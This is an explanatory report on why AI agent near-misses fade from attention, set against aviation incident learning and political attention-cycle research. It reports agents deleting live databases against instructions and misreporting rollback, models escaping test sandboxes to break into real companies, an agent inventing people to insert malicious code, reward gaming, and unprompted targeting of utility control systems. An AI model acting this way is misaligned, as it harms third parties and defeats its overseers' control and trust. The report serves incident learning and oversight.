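# Why AI near-misses fade from attention and what durable incident learning needs

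## What a near-miss is and what learning from one means

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late defence. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long collected reports of their failures, including near-misses, because a near-miss can expose the same weakness as a disaster without the deaths. AI systems that run code and use websites on someone's behalf have had near-misses too. They have deleted live data and entered computers they should not have, mostly with little lasting damage. People do not always learn enough from such events to prevent the next one. In 1974, an airline noticed a warning, investigated it and acted on it, but still left the next aircraft exposed to the same danger.

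On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport. All 92 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) reconstructs the descent from the cockpit recording. The aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer started down. On the approach chart, the 1,800-foot minimum applied only to the last part of the route, after a point called Round Hill, several miles past the mountain. Before that point, the minimum was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, discussed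 it with the crew and decided that the clearance overrode it.

About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, and they narrowly missed the mountaintop before landing normally. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential reporting scheme that grew out of the crash, identifies it as United.

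Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use terms that fit the two flights well. A hazard is a condition of the system. In this case, the hazards were an ambiguous phrase ("cleared for the approach") and a chart whose side view left out the 3,400-foot limit. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have, so the word covers both United's near-miss and TWA's crash. This broad sense is the useful one for preventing the next crash, because the two flights shared a cause but ended differently.

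Incident learning is a change in design, rules or practice that follows from an incident, lasts, and reaches others exposed to the same failure. Aviation learned in this sense after the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching terrain and changed its procedures so that controllers state altitude limits on approaches of this kind. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a page of lessons from the accident, credits the device and its successor with helping to cut such crashes from one in three million flights to fewer than one in twenty million.

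### From event to lasting change

Eight steps lead from a near-miss to learning that lasts. United got through the first five.

1. Event: a crew descends too early and gets away with it.
2. Detection: after landing, the pilots went back over the chart and worked out what they had done.
3. Report: United had started a scheme that January which let pilots report anonymously and promised them no punishment. The crew used it.
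4. Investigation: the airline contacted the Dulles tower and went through the approach with several of its own pilots. All of them read the chart correctly, and United concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA.
5. Corrective action: United sent its crews a notice with four reminders about approach clearances. Its representative also came away from the tower believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles out, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time.
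6. Sharing: the notice stayed inside United. No system existed for passing such details to other airlines, according to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).
7. Retention: whoever holds the lesson has to keep it in force after the people who learned it have moved on.
8. Check for recurrence: somebody has to look for the same failure again. The FAA had no formal channel through which pilots or controllers could report this sort of danger, so a second early descent could easily pass unseen.

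The investigation was weaker than it looks. Asking pilots to read a chart on the ground tests whether a careful person can read it, but is weak evidence of how a crew will read it in cloud and turbulence, just after hearing that they are cleared. The arrangement with the tower also failed. The controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles, and the aircraft then took roughly 20 miles to descend to 1,800 feet, so if it had been cleared at 30 miles, it would probably have passed over the mountain with height to spare. The NTSB describes the arrangement only as something that United's representative "understood".

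The FAA thinks that sharing United's reminders more widely might have saved the TWA flight. One reminder was to review the other altitude minimums before starting down. That may not have been enough, since the TWA captain found the 3,400-foot figure and reasoned it away. But the first reminder was that the words "cleared for approach" generally leave a crew on its own, which contradicts the TWA crew's belief that a controller would not clear them until they were past the high ground. The sources disagree about whom United told. According to the FAA's page, United reported nothing outside the company, but according to the NASA newsletter, it notified the FAA. The NTSB's account, that United spoke to the local tower but sent no recommendation to the FAA, probably explains both versions.

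The FAA had failed to retain an earlier warning before United's crew took off. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA about these clearances and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, then cancelled the notice the following June. In 1974 the handbook still required controllers to state altitude limits or hold back the clearance, but this rule appeared under the heading "radar arrivals". The handbook did not define that term, and the controllers did not count Flight 514 as a radar arrival.

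### What changes when the system is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from anything outside. When an agent gets out of a sandbox and into another company's computers, the event falls under two professional traditions, safety and security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system and security work as protecting the AI system from hostile outsiders. The developer has had a safety failure, but the other company has had a break-in and will handle it as one.

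Much of the aviation chain carries over to agents, but three things about them strain it.

Because many customers run the same model, a flaw in it is present in all their deployments at once, whereas a pilot's misreading of a chart affects only one flight until another pilot repeats it. A single near-miss is therefore more informative than it would be in aviation, and the developer can fix every copy of the model together. A customer who responds by tightening the agent's permissions protects only that customer, much as United's notice protected only United. Shared models also make incidents harder to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among its unsolved questions whether harm from one model across many separate deployments is one incident or several.

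When an AI agent has a near-miss, its log records what it did, but the cause may be a habit it picked up from its training data or from whatever its training rewarded, and the log doesn't show that. Investigators of Flight 514, by contrast, could study the chart and play back the cockpit tape. Public records seldom help. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared existing collections and found that three had no explicit field for how an agent failed: the monitor run by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), the AIAAIC repository of AI controversies, and MIT's incident tracker.

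Developers also soon replace the AI system involved in a near-miss. The US Air Force first queried the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and the same confusion misled a crew seven years later. AI models stay in use for a much shorter time. A failure can disappear with the old model before anyone has explained it, or the new model can inherit it from similar data and methods. Checking for recurrence therefore means testing the new model, which people will think to do only if the lesson is still remembered after the old model is gone.

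Detection also differs, though less fundamentally. United's crew reported on themselves, whereas with AI, problems are detected by automated monitors or by whoever happens to be watching. The monitors miss many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, raised 38.3% of the cases. They also find that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the routine near-miss surveillance in other high-risk industries.

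### Whether a near-miss counts at all

The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the press. Under its definition, it would include United's descent alongside TWA's crash if an AI had been flying. It has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers that have not yet produced any event. For example, researchers' finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software was an issue because the database's editors knew of no one who had exploited the weakness.

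The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in May 2024, counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Anything that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is a hazard. This category is much broader than Wei and Heim's hazard, and it groups near-misses with things that are nowhere near happening. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which sorts news stories automatically, classified as hazards a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a Norwegian plan to limit data centres.

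An entry from the same week shows how the choice of definition can affect what gets counted. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's Claude a routine editing task, and it deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and the syllabus. Someone later recovered the files. The monitor labelled this an incident because the harm was real even though recovery was possible. Another reader could reasonably call it a near-miss because the files were recovered. The AI Incident Database's definition covers the event on either reading, but the OECD's definition would make a near-miss a hazard, which can then be excluded from research. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, screened the events it could find only in the OECD monitor and kept those that reported actual harm, leaving out hazards. Whether an event like this counts as evidence can therefore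 depend on whether someone recovered the files, which doesn't help predict how the agent will behave next time.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow definition. Harm is easier to establish than almost-harm, and a collection that admits every close call requires many judgement calls. When annotators coded an early batch of records in the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 as harm and 15 as near-misses, and could not tell for the other 44. Wei and Heim point to a deeper reason for the split between definitions. A reporting system can aim at learning or at holding companies responsible, and the two aims tend to require conflicting designs. Holding a company responsible requires a victim, or at least some damage, and the laws that oblige companies to report are mostly based on that requirement. People can learn from an event that harmed no one, so the wider definition seems clearly better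 for learning, provided the record also shows which events did harm.

### Attention is not learning

Public attention to an incident means news coverage, discussion and political interest. Institutional learning means that a company, a regulator or a whole industry now does something differently. Either can occur without the other, so news coverage, though easy to count, is not a reliable measure of learning.

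The accident report mentions no headlines about United's near-miss, but the airline still changed what it told its pilots. Aviation now does this routinely. In February 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System sent out 36 alerts on matters unlikely to make the front page, such as airport procedures and air traffic equipment. In AI, failures are often publicized without companies learning from them, if the founder of the AI Incident Database is right. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes companies repeating one another's mistakes because they lack a shared memory, even though the press had already covered most of the failures in the database. McGregor doesn't count the repeats, so this is an experienced observer's judgement more than a measurement.

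Fading news coverage is therefore poor evidence that nobody learned anything, and it may not even show that interest has fallen. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately while shrinking as a share of all AI news, because other AI coverage has grown faster. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations routinely respond to near-misses with changes such as a revised evaluation, a different interface, a new policy or fresh guidance for operators. Such changes would be better evidence of learning, and an outsider can ask whether they are still in force a year later and whether anyone else adopted them.

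Much of this happens out of public view. McGregor argues that companies avoid recording harms caused by their AI because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in court, and that many instead collect complaints and bug reports under names that don't mention harm. If a company is silent after an incident, outsiders therefore can't tell from that whether it fixed the problem thoroughly or not at all. United's notice to its pilots became public only when investigators were examining why another airline's aircraft had hit the mountain.

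## What the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 changed

People who write about AI safety often complain that a vivid failure makes the news and changes little. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened in 2023 to blackmail and hack the philosopher Seth Lazar. Few people worried, because the chatbot had no means of doing either, but agents now do. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, lists nine months of incidents and argues that they should have alarmed policymakers, who ignored nearly all of them.

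The complaint that AI near-misses fade from attention is about half right. Attacks in which people used AI as a tool drew some headlines and then very little response. The complaint fits accidents less well, because companies whose own product had failed often shipped a fix within days, and at least one of those fixes is still in place. Until July 2026, though, the fixes mostly protected only the customers of the company that made them.

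Timing alone is weak evidence that an incident caused a change. A statement from a company or an official naming the incident as the reason is better evidence, although a company under criticism has a motive to present work already under way as a prompt reaction.

### Two deleted databases

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the chief executive of SaaStr.AI, despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave things alone. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The business and technology press in several countries covered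 the story, and more than a year later *The Agent Incident Registry* still used it as its opening example.

Replit had kept a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent experimenting with the code was also working on live data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The separate databases were soon in beta, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* links them to the backlash. They reached customers so quickly that Replit had probably partly built them before the incident, which may have changed their timing more than their design. By 1 August Replit (2025) had also redesigned its database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart.

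Replit has kept the development and live databases separate. Under the rules in its documentation of late November 2026, the agent cannot modify the live database and can view it only through a read-only copy. The rule stayed in place after Replit began replacing its database infrastructure in December 2025, although a company can easily lose a lesson during that kind of rebuild. The one remaining route to the live data is through the development database. If an agent removes a column there, the change carries over when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, so the final safeguard depends on a person reading the warning.

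Nine months after Lemkin's loss, another agent deleted a live database. This one belonged to PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. Replit's fix could not have helped, because no Replit product was involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with a cloud host called Railway. In late April 2026, while trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access key with far broader permissions than the job needed and used it to delete the database. The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane's public account spread quickly online and reached the technology press, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway recovered all the data within days.

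Railway already gave customers who deleted data through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same order directly to its servers, they deleted the data immediately. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, explains that the company extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to backups that week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the agent's deletion as the reason for the change, and no other product fix in these two years has a clearer tie to an incident.

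Publicity seems to have mattered, because Railway already knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked the company's support forum for help on 13 April after deleting the wrong storage volume by the same route. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the documentation had warned of it. A bot later closed the thread as solved. In another thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own built-in agent deleted a database and the disk that held its data after being asked to look into a connection error. Nobody from Railway replied. The April loss was a human mistake, and the other case is undated and rests on one user's word, so neither shows that the company already saw agents as the danger. But a delay before deletion protects against mistakes by both people and agents, and Railway added one only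 after the public case.

Nothing suggests that Railway learned from Replit. Abdelwahab doesn't mention the earlier case, and the two companies fixed different things. Replit kept its agent away from live data, while Railway made deletion reversible. Each protection would have helped the other company's customer. Railway also promised to review how customers choose access keys, because the easiest choice had produced a key with more access than it needed, which the agent found. Cursor and Anthropic, whose products together made up the agent, had issued no statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the recovery.

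Railway's deletion delay was in use that summer, but it did not work smoothly for everyone. In a support thread titled *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer who had accidentally deleted a development database described failing to recover the data from a volume Railway still held.

### Attacks that people directed

No one intended to destroy Lemkin's or Crane's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates such failures from attacks. Of its 487 records, 92 involved no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. These counts include only what people disclosed, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The separation is useful because the remedies differ. A company can respond to an accident by changing its product, but after an attack it also has to catch people who are trying not to be caught, and the victims are usually someone else's customers.

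In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to automate roughly 80 to 90% of the work in several successful intrusions, with human operators steering it. Anthropic made the campaign public two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the story made front pages. On 14 November, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the company described it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

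According to Digital Spirits, Washington's strongest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and the sense of urgency was gone within a month. Anthropic described steps to detect and counter this type of abuse, and its threat team was still at work the following year. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The company says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. A list of disrupted operations can't show whether Claude has become harder to misuse, because nobody knows how many operations went undetected.

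The breach of Mexican government agencies did far more visible damage and got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, with AI doing roughly three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and in the state of Jalisco took administrative control of the infrastructure behind the government's computer systems. Bloomberg reported an early version in February. Although this was actual harm rather than a near-miss, TBPN Digest (2026) mentioned the breach as a secondary item in a story about Anthropic loosening its safety commitments, and at that point counted four agencies and 150 gigabytes of data.

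The breach included a near-miss that blurs the line between misuse and unprompted action. The security firm Dragos reported in May that Claude had also done most of the technical work in an intrusion at a large Mexican water utility. People directed the attack, but the most dangerous idea in it came from Claude. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in the utility's physical equipment when Claude, without being asked, identified the systems that controlled it, rated them as a valuable target and drew up a way in.

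Digital Spirits found little or no reaction from the media or policymakers to the spying campaign, the breach or JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig described on 1 July as apparently automated from end to end. This is one writer's impression, from an essay that argues warnings go unheeded and focuses on American policy. Mexican agencies may have changed their defences without telling anyone. But the essay's judgement seems right for public policy, since neither the spying campaign nor the breach has led to a law, an official demand or an industry rule.

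### An escape reported in a system card

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on its tests of the model, was published in April 2026 and ran to 244 pages. It disclosed that the model could escape its sandbox, and that it had once reached the open internet and then posted on public web pages without being told to. Digital Spirits describes this as an early sign of what caused widespread alarm in July, disclosed in a long document that few people would read.

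Anthropic did make large changes that spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, paused most new product features, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It says it did this because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because its own use of agents had outgrown the old controls. It does not name the escape, so these changes belong with the responses that came at about the same time as an incident but have no stated link to it.

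Two other changes were responses to specific near-misses, in the ordinary industrial sense, that never made the news. In February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

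In its April security work, Anthropic hardened the systems that ran training and internal work but, as it later admitted, paid much less attention to tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners. By April, a Claude model had already broken out of one of those tests and into real companies' systems, and nobody had noticed.

### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. Unlike United's 1974 warning, which never reached TWA, OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to look for the same failure.

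The search covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and found three cases on the second. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required finding a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

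- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and through one of them the model got into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

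Anthropic contacted the three companies on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. In August, staff gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of test runs that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and reported no further case of similar severity.

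These disclosures reached general audiences. Fortune (2026) and PBS covered Anthropic's cases the next day. The clearest sign of a shift in attention is The Star's column *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Its writer had once talked with Nate Soares, a prominent voice on extinction risk from AI, but decided not to write about it because other issues seemed more pressing. The summer's incidents changed the writer's mind.

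By the end of August, Anthropic had made several changes and tied most of them to the incidents. An automated monitor now blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment before the action runs, and alerts a person. Outside partners who test unreleased models with weakened safeguards must verify before every test that the environment is sealed, state what the model may touch, and watch the run as it happens. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of the month. An independent review by METR was still only planned then, but in September the company announced a signed agreement that gave METR access to records and staff.

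Anthropic's account of the cause also changed. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in how the models are disposed to act. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated reasoning. When staff re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it continued in most reruns. A sealed sandbox would have been enough to address the July diagnosis, but the September one also called for new tests before release and changes in training.

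Early results from those tests are mixed. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

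The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. KRDO reported that agents in 10 of the institute's test runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of the runs used Mythos 5 and the rest used an OpenAI model. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's report on the most serious run, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to win over the volunteer who maintained it. An alert on the institute's network exposed the agent, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a better-sealed sandbox would not have prevented the incident. Anthropic's new rules cover such tests only in outline. The company will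 work out with each evaluator whether they can detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

Meta then disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed similar intrusions. Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to search their records as it had done. The order of events is the only evidence that this appeal, or OpenAI's example, led to the two later disclosures.

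### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's own disclosure in October is the strongest evidence that July's lesson had limits. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August.

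By August Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests and was rebuilding them. Its new advice to partners warned that agents tend to look for another way round when the intended target is offline, which is roughly what happened with the form. The form-filling tests seem not to have had the same protection, presumably because nobody thought they were dangerous. In another case, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it only in late September, after publishing the results of its search through 481 million records. That search was designed to find break-ins, so it may not have been able to recognise a false police report.

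The consequences for the public were small, but the coverage was substantial. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) picked up a New York Times report that the agents had tried to get into a range of government websites. The White House's AI task force promptly told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) attributes the demand to Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic also revised its testing process, according to EconoTimes. About a week after the demand, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an agent oversteps its controls. The visa case probably affected the guidance's reception more than its contents, since three agencies could hardly have drafted it in a week, although Hoefer places it in the same run of events.

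### Official letters and a shelved model

Lawmakers had begun to react two months earlier. On 3 August the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity summoned OpenAI to a briefing, and the same day fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve all its data on the Hugging Face breach. Both letters name the breach, so they were clearly responses to it. Nobody sent Anthropic a comparable letter that day, though it had disclosed three break-ins. Digital Spirits suggests that OpenAI's case looked worse because its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A letter doesn't change how a company tests its models, but a demand to preserve records makes an event harder to forget.

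The most expensive decision of the period, OpenAI's choice to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, has a weaker link to the incidents. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The release had been planned for October, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal account that Reuters relayed mentions increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The second fault closely resembles what went wrong at Hugging Face, and OpenAI may well have judged the test results more harshly after spending two months answering for that breach, though the reason Jain gave was the tests. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so the higher standard seems to have lasted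 into the autumn. The company still released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

For several of these changes, the latest public evidence stops short of December 2026.

| Event | Coverage | What changed within about three months | Link to the event | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Business and technology press, several countries | Separate development and live databases | Chief executive announced it in response | In force, late November 2026 |
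| GTG-1002, disclosed November 2025 | Front pages, then a quick decline | Detection work at Anthropic; one shared congressional hearing | Anthropic names the campaign | Threat team still active, September 2026 |
| Mexican breach, reported February 2026 | Slight for its scale | No public rule or official demand | None | No policy response by August 2026 |
| Mythos Preview escape, April 2026 | Little; deep in a long document | Company-wide security work at Anthropic | Same period; Anthropic gives other reasons | Most teams had finished by early summer; partners' tests left out |
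| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Social media and technology press | 48-hour undo on all deletions at Railway | Railway names the deletion | In use, summer 2026 |
| Anthropic's four cases, disclosed July to September 2026 | General news | Blocking monitor, partner rules, new pre-release tests | Anthropic names the cases; OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search | In force, September 2026 |
| UK institute's test, August 2026 | General news | Outline rules for tests with internet access | Anthropic cites it alongside its own cases | Details still open at the end of August 2026 |
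| Meta and Google cases, August and September 2026 | General news | No specific change identified | None | Unknown |
| Visa applications and police tip, disclosed October 2026 | General news | White House demand for immediate disclosure; revised tests at Anthropic | Reporters attribute the demand to the disclosures | Revised tests reported, 5 December 2026 |

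## Why public and political attention falls away

Public interest in a problem usually fades before anyone solves it. Railway could extend its deletion delay while people were still sharing the PocketOS story, but a law takes months at least, and by then most people have moved on. Political scientists have studied this since the 1970s, mainly through disasters and long-running social problems. More recently, other researchers have measured how quickly people stop talking about a subject. Most of this work predates AI agents and little of it deals with near-misses, so it applies only partly to AI near-misses.

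### Five stages of public interest

The best-known account is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that many American domestic problems go through.

In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public later noticed them. The next stage is alarmed discovery, which often follows a dramatic event and comes with a burst of optimism that somebody can fix the problem quickly. Downs attributed this optimism to strong public pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

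In the third stage, people slowly realise how much money a fix would take and what else they would have to give up. Downs's example was traffic and smog. Both come largely from cars, which millions of people want to keep driving, so part of the problem is an arrangement that benefits many people. In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then the public is usually discovering another issue, which draws attention away.

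The post-problem stage is a long period of low interest with occasional revivals. It differs from the pre-problem stage in that programmes started during the alarm usually survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty, still existed in 1972 even though poverty had faded as a central issue. Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

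Not all problems go through the cycle. Those that do tend to harm a minority, usually under 15% of the population, to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack lasting excitement. AI agents that delete databases or escape from test environments fit the first two conditions well, since they have directly harmed few people and many customers want to use them. They fit the third less well, because an AI escape makes a more exciting story than poor public transport, and each new one gives journalists a reason to return to the subject. On Downs's account, attention should therefore revive often, which is roughly what happened between July and October 2026.

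The order of the stages is harder to match. Interest in GTG-1002, the spying campaign that used Claude, faded within a month. The public can hardly have weighed the cost of a remedy and found it too high in that time, so boredom and competition from other news probably explain the loss of interest without that third stage.

Downs relied on observation rather than counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, during or just after the height of public concern. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s. Activity then declined but mostly stayed above its old level. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak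 decade than before it.

Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, isn't among those five, and by Peters and Hogwood's figures it was no more active afterwards. Reorganising an agency also isn't the same as changing its policy, and data grouped by decade are far too coarse to capture a story that lasts three weeks. The study does support the slower part of Downs's account, that a surge of concern can leave a government more active for years. That depends on the government having acted during the surge.

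### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments act at some moments and not others. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his model, which has three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should deal with, sometimes because of a major event. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals, and the strongest are technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and changes in public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens for a while, and people with a proposal ready have a chance to get it adopted.

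This makes fading attention look less hopeless than it does in Downs's account. Attention doesn't have to last long enough for someone to invent a solution if a workable one already exists when attention arrives.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda and can open a window for policy change. Kingdon found that crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy, partly because the harm from a transport accident is concentrated. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of research on focusing events, describes them as sudden, rare and harmful. Near-misses lack that harm, which makes it harder for them to attract the same attention.

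Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, has spent years comparing disasters that changed policy with disasters that didn't. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, everyone could see the damage, and public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

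Birkland's later book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) identifies conditions that turn awareness into new policy, including media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, groups already campaigning on it, and policy ideas that are already developed. The Exxon Valdez case easily met the last condition, because Congress had been arguing over legislation for fourteen years. Media attention is only one of these conditions, which helps explain why an event can get heavy coverage without leading to new policy.

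On this evidence, Three Mile Island is a discouraging precedent for AI. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The Exxon Valdez spill is the better model for legislation, but most agent near-misses look nothing like it, because something like a stolen credential can't be photographed. Birkland was studying politics, though, and an accident that leaves Congress deadlocked may still change how engineers work.

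Organised groups also shape how people interpret an event. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a focusing event. This began within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, as people used the breach to argue for both tighter and looser rules. Kahn and Forlini quote Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, calling for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. They also quote Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who wanted fewer restrictions on models. Closed American models had refused to help analyse the attack because the requests looked like hacking, so Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model instead. Within a week, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, which Platformer's *A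 big week for AI denialism* describes as mostly a lobbying effort.

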